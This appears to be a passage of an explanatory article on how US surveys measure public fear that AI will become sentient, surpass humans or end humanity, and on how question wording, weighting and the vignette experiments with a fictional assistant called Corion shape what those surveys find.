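# Public fear that AI will become sentient and surpass human abilities: how surveys measure it and how it changed after 2023

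## The fear, the surveys that track it and how to read a poll

Since 2021, survey researchers have repeatedly asked Americans whether artificial intelligence (AI) has feelings or will develop them, whether it will surpass human abilities, and how much the prospect worries them. The surveys measure several beliefs and worries, but journalists tend to report the answers as a single public fear that machines will become sentient and take over. Checking a claim such as "more people fear sentient AI than before" requires first establishing which belief or worry it refers to. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and may not apply elsewhere.

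### Four statements that headlines run together

*Sentience* is the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *Consciousness* is the broader capacity to have any inner experience, although many pollsters and respondents use the two words interchangeably. Neither word means intelligence. Few people think a chess program feels pleasure when it wins, even though it can beat every human player.

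Headline writers often merge four statements: that AI is sentient now, that it will become sentient one day, that it will surpass people, and that it will escape human control or end humanity. Researchers use the term *superintelligence* for an AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains. Such an AI could have no feelings at all. An AI could also have feelings and pose no danger to anyone. *Loss of control*, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, requires the systems to be capable but doesn't require them to be sentient.

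YouGov (2026), a polling and market research firm, asked about intelligence and consciousness separately in a survey of 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. Respondents said how likely they thought it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people" and, in another question, that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness". The answer options for consciousness ran from "They already have" to "Definitely won't happen", so one scale covered both the belief that AI is conscious today and the expectation that it will be. Adding up all the affirmative answers therefore gives the share of people who hold either view, not the share who think today's AI is conscious.

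Surpassing people can also mean several things. YouGov listed 22 kinds of professional work, from translating languages to conducting therapy, and asked each respondent to compare AI with human professionals on a random 15 of them, both as it is now and as they expect it to be in a decade. Someone may think AI is already the better translator and still doubt that it will ever run a business well. When a poll uses the phrase "more intelligent than people", respondents have to decide for themselves which of these abilities count.

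All these questions measure what people expect, and someone who expects conscious machines may welcome or pity them. To measure worry, YouGov had to ask respondents how concerned they were. There are two kinds of worry. Fear of AI consciousness is worry that an AI will have feelings, awareness or wishes. Fear of AI capability is worry that an AI will outperform people, escape their control or destroy them, whether or not it feels anything.

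### How the subject reached the public

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him the following month. Scientists and philosophers generally disagreed with him too, but the Sentience Institute, an American research group, credits the episode with alerting the public to the possibility of living with sentient AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser have the kind of conversation that had persuaded Lemoine.

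In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause developing certain large AI systems for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Lemoine's claim had been about sentience, but the argument of the letter and the statement doesn't depend on whether an AI feels anything. The public encountered both fears within twelve months, which may be part of why people blur them.

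### The AIMS survey

The main survey series on beliefs about AI sentience is the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, which began in 2021. The Institute relies on donations and has a stake in the findings, because it studies how far people extend moral concern to AI and uses the results partly to judge where advocacy might succeed. However, its researchers publicly register their hypotheses and methods before analysing the answers, and they publish the data.

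Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) surveyed 1,232 US adults for the first wave, in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited them to quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The 2023 wave came after the release of ChatGPT, and *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) presents it as a chance to see what had changed. Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute also surveyed 1,099 adults in a one-time supplement on AI safety, regulation and language models. These three surveys had 3,500 respondents in total (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), which leaves 1,169 for the main 2023 wave. The next wave, in November and December 2024, had 1,099 respondents, the same number as the supplement (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Another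 wave and another supplement followed in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

Unlike most pollsters, the AIMS researchers define their terms for respondents. In their survey, sentience means "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". "Robots/AIs" means intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, now or in the future, and explicitly includes virtual copies of human brains.

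In 2021 they then asked respondents whether any existing robots/AIs were sentient, and whether "it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient". Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to both questions. They were also asked to guess how many years it would be until AI becomes sentient, and to say how likely this is to happen within a century. Because the definition is broad, a person who thinks sentient AI is possible may have in mind a digital copy of a brain rather than a chatbot.

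The survey measures *perceived threat* by averaging how strongly respondents agree that robots/AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. None of these three items mentions sentience, so the measure is closer to fear of AI capability than to fear of AI consciousness. Respondents also say whether they agree with "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", but their answers don't isolate fear either, since a person may want a ban because sentient machines would be dangerous or because the machines could suffer.

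### YouGov's extinction question

YouGov runs the best-known series of polls on the fear that AI will cause human extinction. It asks Americans "how concerned, if at all," they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...". They can answer very concerned, somewhat concerned, not very concerned, not at all concerned or not sure.

YouGov first asked about extinction on 3 April 2023, in a very large poll of 20,810 US adults, and published the answers as *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). It later explained that the extinction question came last of three, after one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one on the pause letter that quoted the signatories' fears. Readers objected that this order might have made people more worried, and within days YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, with different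 questions before the one on extinction.

YouGov repeated the question in November 2023 with 1,989 adults and has kept asking it. A YouGov article compares results from March and June 2025, and the spring 2026 poll included the question. In September 2026, YouGov broke the answers down by political leaning in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The wording has barely changed. Some polls cover all US adults and others only citizens, but the two groups overlap heavily.

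Each survey series can measure change only from its first reading. The AIMS researchers took theirs before Lemoine's public claim, the release of ChatGPT and the open letter, so they can compare attitudes before and after these events. YouGov first asked about extinction some days after the letter appeared, so its polls cannot show what Americans would have answered in 2021.

Few surveys repeat questions of this kind. Our World in Data, a site that compiles long-run statistics, says that most surveys on AI provide only a snapshot. Among the few exceptions, it names two other recurring YouGov questions, one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence and one on jobs. A single snapshot cannot show a change in opinion, and neither can a comparison of two snapshots from different pollsters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September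 that 73% of Americans were concerned, compared with 45% in YouGov's poll that spring. Much of the gap could come from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to accept than AI that *will* end the human race.

### Reading a result

The published figure for concern is usually the sum of two answers. YouGov's 45% from spring 2026 combines the 18% of respondents who were very concerned about extinction with the 27% who were somewhat concerned, so more than half of the people it counts chose the milder answer. The sum can also look wrong by a point, because pollsters add before they round. YouGov once asked about technology in general and reported 14% very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned as a total of 41%.

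A further 18% were not sure. YouGov counts them in the total, so its 45% is a share of all respondents. For agree-or-disagree items, the AIMS researchers calculate percentages only among people who gave an opinion. By that method, YouGov's 45% would become about 54%. In the first AIMS wave, an average of about 11% of respondents chose "no opinion" on the threat items. For the yes-or-no questions on sentience, however, the AIMS researchers keep "not sure" answers in the total.

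Polls also differ in how they choose respondents. Some pollsters draw a *random sample*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, or build a standing panel from people chosen that way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults from such a panel. YouGov uses an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys. For its second poll of April 2023, it drew a random set of profiles from a large government survey and then looked for panel members who resembled them.

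No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters use *weighting*, which counts some respondents more than others until the sample has the right proportions of, say, young people or people without a degree. In 2026, YouGov weighted by traits including age, education, region and past vote. The weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent counted as about five people and another as about a twentieth of one. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster chooses. If volunteers feel differently about computers than other people of the same age, education and politics, that difference stays in the result.

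The *margin of error* describes how far a percentage might stray from the true one through the luck of the draw. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 1,100 respondents and an even split, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,100), or about 0.030, which is plus or minus 3 percentage points. An even split gives the largest margin, which pollsters usually publish for the whole survey.

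YouGov nevertheless printed ±3.8 points for its 1,099 respondents. The difference comes from the weights. When a few people's answers count for much more than others', the sample behaves like a smaller one. A standard approximation divides the sample size by the *design effect*, which is one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation (for weights that average one). YouGov's standard deviation was 0.809, so its design effect is 1 + 0.809², or about 1.65. Dividing 1,099 by 1.65 leaves an effective sample of roughly 660 people, for which the formula gives 3.8 points. The AIMS samples needed weights that varied less. Pauketat and colleagues report effective sizes of 942 for 2021 and 1,023 for 2024, which makes their margins a little over 3 points.

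The margin of error is wider for a change between two polls than for either poll alone, because chance affects both. If each poll has a margin of 3.8 points, the margin on the difference is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points, so a rise from 45% to 49% could be due to chance. Margins are also wider for small groups within a poll. YouGov's 1,099 respondents included 209 people aged 65 or over, and the margin for that group is nearly 7 points before accounting for weighting.

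These calculations assume a random sample. Pollsters who use an opt-in panel have to assume that weighting makes the volunteers as representative as a random sample. The margin of error doesn't include any error that arises if that assumption is wrong, or if a question is leading.

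## Telling fear of a conscious AI from fear of a powerful one

A large, well-weighted sample does not fix a question that asks two things at once, which survey methodologists call a *double-barrelled* question. If a pollster asks people whether they worry that AI will "become sentient and surpass humans", someone who expects AI to surpass humans without becoming sentient cannot answer accurately. Some people with that view will say yes because they worry about AI surpassing humans, and others will say no because they do not expect it to become sentient.

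A poll question that combines the two fears can hide how common each one is. Suppose 70% of people worry about AI surpassing humans and 40% worry about it becoming sentient. Because the two shares add up to 110%, at least 10% of people must have both worries, and at most 40% can. The poll result could be as low as 10% if respondents say yes only when they have both worries, or as high as 100% if they say yes when they have either one. A rise between two years is just as hard to interpret, because either worry may have grown or people may have understood the question differently.

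Asking two separate questions lets researchers count the two fears separately. But a respondent who reads only the word "sentient" may still picture a machine with plans of its own and answer with that machine in mind. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to control what respondents picture.

### Experiments with an assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) used vignette experiments to compare sentience with *autonomy*, the capacity to govern oneself. In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read different short descriptions and then answer the same questions.

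They began with three pilot studies, with 374 US adults in total, to learn what the public means by "autonomy" and "sentience". In the first, 124 people defined the words. They wrote about independence, freedom, decision-making and control for autonomy, and about feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness for sentience. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Their idea of autonomy was compact, consisting of free will, self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. Their idea of sentience was more mixed, centring on emotions, pain and pleasure but also including self-awareness, human-like intelligence, being alive and, as with autonomy, free will. In the third, 150 people tried out draft descriptions.

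The ranking suggests a problem for polls that leave "sentient" undefined. Researchers may mean only the capacity for good and bad experiences, but many respondents take the word to include intelligence and free will, which are part of the fear of a powerful AI.

The four experiments that followed had 2,702 participants, all US adults from Prolific, a website that recruits research volunteers. Pauketat and colleagues registered their hypotheses beforehand. Every participant read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

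Experiment 1, with 254 people, varied Corion's autonomy. One group read that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time. In their example, a cool breeze enters the room, and Corion switches itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion can never turn itself on. In their example, Corion stays off when the breeze comes, until someone needs a calculation.

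Experiment 2, with 256 people, kept the breeze but varied whether Corion was sentient. In one version Corion "felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room" and stayed content long afterwards, while in the other it felt nothing. Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the facts about autonomy and sentience, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The facts were labelled as being about autonomy or sentience in experiment 3, but not in experiment 4, in case the labels clashed with readers' own ideas.

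All participants then read the same story about Corion's working day, in which a boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime. They rated how much autonomy, sentience and mind Corion has, each from 0 to 100. The mind rating measures *mind perception*, how far people attribute thinking and feeling to something. Participants also answered questions about AI in general: whether people should treat AIs with respect, whether fairness applies to AIs, whether AIs may harm people, and whether governments should ban advanced kinds of AI. The questions about harm resemble those the AIMS survey uses to measure perceived threat.

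The descriptions affected people's perceptions of Corion as intended. People who had read that it was autonomous rated its autonomy at 75 on average, compared with 12 among those who had read that it wasn't. For sentience, the averages were 69 and 6.

The table gives the other effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The *d* values for experiments 1 and 2 are as published, and those for experiments 3 and 4 are approximated from the published *F* statistics with the formula *d* = 2√(*F*/*df*), where *df* is the error degrees of freedom. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

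| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Corion has the other capacity (sentience or autonomy) | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | n.s. | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | n.s. | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
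| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |

Sentience did much more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind. It also raised moral consideration slightly more in experiments 3 and 4, which tested both descriptions on the same pool of people. But autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience raised perceived harm only in experiment 2.

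However, autonomy has only a small effect on perceived harm (*d* = 0.28). If readers were paired at random, one from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would be more worried in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. In experiment 4, the largest of the four, the effect was even smaller and barely reached statistical significance. One reason may be that the questions about harm concerned AI in general, and a page about an office assistant is unlikely to change someone's view of the whole technology much.

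Pauketat and colleagues found that sentience had a larger average effect across all outcomes (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). That average is a poor guide to fear because it mixes perceived harm with outcomes on which sentience had a far larger effect.

Neither experiment 3 nor experiment 4 clearly showed that people fear the combination of sentience and autonomy most. In experiment 3, people who read about a Corion with both felt more threatened than those who read about one with neither or with sentience alone, but not detectably more than those who read about one with autonomy alone. In experiment 4, perceived harm did not differ reliably between any of the four groups.

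Asking about support for bans was a poor substitute for asking about fear. Autonomy never changed support for bans. Sentience raised it in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and made no difference in experiment 4.

These experiments separate reactions to an AI's feelings from reactions to its independence. The descriptions varied whether Corion sets its own goals but not how intelligent it is, so the experiments can't isolate reactions to superior intelligence. The results are therefore relevant to the part of the fear of AI capability that concerns control, and much less to the fear that machines will outperform people.

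### How "sentient" comes to sound dangerous

In experiment 2, participants read nothing about Corion's independence, but those who learned that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who learned that it had none. The reverse inference was weaker, as learning that Corion was autonomous in experiment 1 raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points. Experiments 3 and 4 show the same imbalance, although participants in those experiments read explicit statements of which capacities Corion had.

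This could explain why sentience seemed threatening in experiment 2 but not in later experiments. Readers told that an AI has feelings may conclude that it also has wishes and makes its own choices, and that conclusion may be what alarms them. If so, the alarm should fade when the text says whether the AI is autonomous, because they no longer have to guess. In experiments 3 and 4 the text did say, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. An exploratory analysis of experiment 4 also suggested that the descriptions affected perceived harm by changing how autonomous Corion seemed.

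Pauketat and colleagues considered two other explanations for the change. The labels in experiment 3 might have seemed wrong to participants who think of autonomy as part of sentience, but the result was the same in experiment 4, which had no labels. Experiment 3 also took place after the release of ChatGPT, and news about AI may have changed how people react to the idea of a sentient machine. This explanation is harder to rule out, because only a repeat of experiment 2 could separate the effect of the news from that of the added facts about autonomy. The researchers also acknowledge that an AI with feelings but no independence is harder to imagine than the other three kinds, so some participants may have failed to imagine it.

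The researchers draw on earlier research to explain why autonomy is the more threatening of the two. People feel more threatened when a nonhuman has a capacity they consider uniquely human, such as autonomy, than when it has one that humans share with chimpanzees and chickens, such as feeling pain.

If this account is right, a poll that finds widespread fear of "sentient AI" may largely have measured fear of an AI that acts independently. Splitting the double-barrelled question would not fully solve this problem, because the word "sentient" would still make people think of independence.

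### Sentient robots in a list of worries

A single question about sentient machines also gives no sense of scale. Researchers can supply one by asking the same people about other worries.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. They drew respondents from an opt-in panel and matched them to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents rated eight possible outcomes of AI development from 1, "not at all concerned", to 7, "extremely concerned". One outcome was "In the not-too-distant future, robots could become sentient or conscious."

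| Possible outcome | Mean concern (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 |
| AI-generated calls or messages trick people out of personal information | 5.26 |
| AI threatens a job you trained for and enjoy | 4.56 |
| Kindergarten children prefer robot teachers to people | 4.47 |
| Robots become sentient or conscious | 4.42 |
| Predictive technology leads to over-policing | 4.29 |
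| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 |

Sentient robots ranked fifth on the list of concerns, slightly below the list's average. The order of the middle items is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for sentient robots (4.30 to 4.53) overlaps with those of the two items above and the two below. Sentient robots clearly worried people less than election fakes and scams, and more than robots in elder care. About 37% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about sentient robots, while about 24% were concerned only a little or not at all.

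It is less clear what those 37% feared. The survey opened with a short definition of AI, but the item doesn't define "sentient" or "conscious", or specify whether the robots would be dangerous, pitiable or merely strange. Nothing else on the list mentions superintelligence or loss of control, so a respondent who mainly feared machines taking over had no better option than the item about sentient robots. Palm and colleagues also combine the two fears when they introduce the subject, referring to "sentient robots that threaten the future of humankind".

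The survey also cannot show who is especially afraid of sentient machines. It found that women were more concerned than men, and that people who used tools like ChatGPT were less concerned than others. But the statistical model used a scale built from all eight items, so these differences are in overall worry about AI.

### Worry about AI and worry for it

A survey by Clearer Thinking, which runs its own psychological studies, comes closer to separating the two fears. In October 2025, it asked 403 people in the US to rate 16 concerns, shown one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*).

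Misinformation was the top concern, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Giving up more and more control to AI ranked seventh. Superintelligence ranked 13th, behind plagiarism, biased algorithms and people passing off AI work as their own. AI suffering ranked last. It was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and its confidence interval didn't overlap with that of any other concern.

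The last-place item measured concern for AI rather than fear of it. It asked whether AI systems might feel pain or distress, for instance while people use or control them. A person could be terrified of a conscious machine but indifferent to its pain, and would then give this item a zero, so the low score doesn't show that Americans have little fear of conscious machines. Travis M. suggests the score may be low because people think AI suffering is improbable or because they think it wouldn't matter morally. Neither reason concerns whether they would feel safe around such a machine, which none of the 16 items asked about.

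Palm and colleagues' survey also asked about machines acquiring feelings. Average concern that robots could become sentient was above the middle of its scale, whereas average concern that AI could suffer was below the middle in the other survey. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different samples, scales and dates, but it suggests that pity accounts for only part of the concern about sentient robots.

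The 13th place for superintelligence needs care too. Travis M. is confident that the top three items lead and that AI suffering comes last, but less certain of the order in between, because many neighbouring items had overlapping confidence intervals. The average for superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned". The definition participants read also combined several ideas, describing an AI that far surpasses people in every domain, gains the power to shape civilisation, and may use it harmfully. Both this definition and the seventh-placed item, which described people gradually handing over decisions, involve loss of control. The two items show that people worry about losing control, but not how they would rank a sudden loss of it.

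Every pair of concerns also correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried more about one thing, including AI suffering, tended to worry more about the others. Travis M. ran a *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, and found that one dimension accounted for about 50% of the variation. This is consistent with the average correlation, because if 16 items all correlate at 0.48, a single dimension should account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16 of the variation, or about 51%.

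Travis M. interprets this dimension as a person's overall concern about AI. Some of it may instead reflect how people use the scale, since all 16 questions ran in the same direction and a person who tends to pick high numbers would score high on all of them. Either way, an answer about sentient or superintelligent machines partly measures something more general. If fear of sentient AI rises from one year to the next, a researcher needs other questions from the same two surveys to tell whether that specific fear grew or people became more worried about AI in general.

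The study also tested whether detail makes people more afraid. Two hundred randomly chosen participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included a scenario in which a billion AIs work together, each smarter than the smartest human, and a warning that one going out of control could end all life on Earth.

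Across the 16 concerns, people who read the long descriptions scored an average of 0.14 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that giving respondents more detail is unlikely to skew survey results much. The finding makes it less plausible that vivid examples alone produce the high levels of concern. But with about 200 people in each group, the test could have missed a small real effect, and an average over 16 concerns could hide a larger effect on one of them. Both groups also read the same opening definition, so the test cannot show what would happen if that definition changed.

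### What the AI Anxiety Scale adds up

Psychologists often prefer a ready-made questionnaire to single items, and for this subject many use the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. They defined AI anxiety as fear that inhibits a person from interacting with AI, as Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak (2025) recall in *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*. That purpose shaped the questions. The scale has 21 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7, in four groups:

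| Group | Items | Subject | Closest fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Having to learn and use AI | Neither |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking over people's work | Capability, as far as work is concerned |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Risks of AI in society | Capability |
| AI configuration | 3 | Humanoid AI | Consciousness, but only indirectly |

*Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025) describes "sociotechnical blindness" as anxiety that comes from seeing technology as an unstoppable force and overlooking how much AI depends on people. Of the four groups, it is the closest to the fear of losing control.

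The configuration items don't clearly measure fear of conscious machines. A sample item in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (2026) reads "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary". Looking human is separate from being conscious, since a robot can look human without feeling anything and a chatbot has no body. Someone who is uneasy around mannequins might agree with the item without ever having wondered whether a robot has an inner life.

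Many researchers add up all 21 answers. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, Du (2026) surveyed 453 Chinese music students between May and July 2026 and reported an average total of 83.85 on a range from 21 to 147, or almost exactly 4 per item, the middle of the scale. Students with higher totals were less optimistic about their careers. This is unsurprising because 14 of the 21 items concern learning and jobs, and it is not evidence of how the students regard conscious or uncontrollable machines.

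Two people with quite different fears can get the same total. Someone terrified of humanoid robots might rate the three humanoid items 7, the maximum, and the other 18 items 1, for a total of 39. Someone moderately worried about employment might rate the six job items 4 and the other 15 items 1, which also adds up to 39.

Keung and So kept the four groups separate when they surveyed 110 people in Hong Kong. The averages were 3.25 for job replacement, 3.17 for sociotechnical blindness, 2.51 for configuration and 2.38 for learning. People who had come across AI more often scored higher on sociotechnical blindness (a correlation of 0.24) but not noticeably higher on the other three. With so few participants and so many correlations, that link may be due to chance, but a single total score could not have shown it.

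Researchers still widely use total scores. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* treats the scale as a measure of one general anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026), a meta-analysis, draws on studies that used either the full scale or a 16-item version. Average totals can show whether one profession is more uneasy about AI than another, but not whether people have become more afraid of sentient AI, because a rise could come entirely from the items about jobs.

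Alshaibani and colleagues used the answers of 219 academics and graduate students in Saudi Arabia to build a different questionnaire with the same title and abbreviation. It measures worry about inaccurate AI output, plagiarism, missing university guidelines and the loss of research skills. They note that other researchers list existential risk and artificial consciousness as separate AI anxieties, but their own questionnaire measures neither.

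An older questionnaire, the *Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale* (Nomura and colleagues, 2006), comes closer to measuring fear of consciousness. It includes the statement "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", which is directly about unease and mentions only feelings as the cause. Another statement, "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings", is about danger rather than discomfort. The questionnaire also covers the opposite reaction, with items on whether respondents would make friends with robots that had emotions or find them comforting.

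Even the statement about emotions leaves readers to decide what else such a robot would be like, and readers in experiment 2 tended to assume that an AI with feelings also had a will. To measure unease about feelings alone, the statement would have to add that the robot still does only what people tell it to.

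## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Three American polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how many people think AI could wipe out humanity. In September, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival. In a poll by the news organisation Politico the same month, 63% of adults rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as moderate or higher (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). But when the online magazine The Argument polled voters around the start of June, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

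| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | What they judged | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
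| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

All three figures could be accurate, and they could have come from the same people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might well be very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. The same person might call the risk moderate and still deny that extinction is likely, because most people take "likely" to mean more probable than not.

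The result also depends on which answers the pollster adds together. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Leaving out the moderate group would have cut the headline figure from 63% to 37%, which is much closer to The Argument's 27%.

Besides wording its question differently, The Argument polled only registered voters, three months before Politico's poll. Shortly before Politico's poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down together. Some people may have changed their minds over the summer, but these polls can't show how many.

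Journalists then changed the wording again. Politico's respondents had only rated a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented the result as fear. Landymore (2026) used an even stronger word in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although 22% of respondents had said the risk was very small or nonexistent and another 26% had called it moderate.

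### Concern, likelihood and daily worry

Asking directly about concern doesn't fully solve this problem. YouGov's extinction question asks how concerned people are about "the possibility" that AI will end the human race. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could understand this question in several ways. They might report how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could answer "very concerned" because it would be a catastrophe, while someone who puts the chance at 30% could answer "not very concerned" because they have stopped dwelling on things they can't change.

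Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It recruited 2,444 US adults on Prolific and adjusted their answers statistically to match the population. The poll took place within weeks of YouGov's first polls on the subject, and the results were much less dramatic:

| Question, April 2023 | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concern that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
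| YouGov: likelihood that AI will cause extinction, with no deadline | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities: worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | A fair amount or more | 28% |
| Rethink Priorities: extinction from AI within 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities: extinction from AI within 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% |

Fewer people reported worry when asked about their daily lives than when asked about extinction alone, even though the daily question covered every negative effect of AI. Less than 10% said in response to the daily question that they worried a lot. Many people apparently express concern when a pollster raises the subject but seldom think about it otherwise.

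The same respondents answered for both 10 and 50 years, so the difference between 9% and 22% must come from the deadline, not the sample. YouGov's 44% may be higher still partly because its question had no deadline, so the figure also includes people who were thinking of the distant future. However, YouGov also used a different sample and different answer options, and respondents may choose "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely".

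Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. It asked them to guess what share of Americans think extinction within 10 years is at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have understated their own belief or overestimated other people's, and the poll doesn't show which.

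The ambiguity of "concerned" matters most when survey results change. If more people say they are concerned, more people may think extinction is probable, or people may be more upset about a danger they consider no more likely than before. Pollsters can tell which has changed by asking about both likelihood and worry.

### "Could", "if" and "not sure"

Quinnipiac's 73% is also far above YouGov's 45% from spring 2026. Besides the difference between "could" and "will", Quinnipiac asked about a threat, which humanity might survive, while YouGov asked about the end of the human race.

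The answer options also differ. YouGov offers "not sure", which 18% chose that spring. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March offered only levels of concern when it asked about AI and jobs. In Quinnipiac's September question on survival, only about 2% gave no opinion. Excluding undecided respondents from both pollsters' results would shrink the gap from 28 points to about 20. The "not sure" option could therefore explain about 8 points, assuming unsure people would have split like everyone else.

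Timing probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 20 points. In the breakdown YouGov published in September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Both figures are lower than Quinnipiac's figure for all adults.

Adding a condition to the question can further raise the share of people who say harm is likely. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group behind the 2023 pause letter, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone can agree with this and still think harm is unlikely, because they expect companies to build the safeguards. For example, a person might give harm a 90% chance without safeguards and a 5% chance with them, and think there is a 20% chance that companies will leave them out. The overall chance of harm is then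 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%, so that person would answer "very likely" to the conditional question but "unlikely" if the condition were removed.

### Statements to agree or disagree with

Many surveys present a statement and ask whether people agree. The weakness of this format is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People may agree out of politeness, or because agreeing takes less thought than finding an objection. If all the statements in a survey are alarming, this tendency makes people seem more afraid than they are.

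Researchers can look for acquiescence by including statements that point in opposite directions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 AIMS supplement, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The two figures add up to 105.1%.

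If *a* is the share of people who agree with both statements and *b* the share who agree with neither, everyone else agrees with exactly one, and the two percentages must add up to

2*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) = 1 + *a* − *b*.

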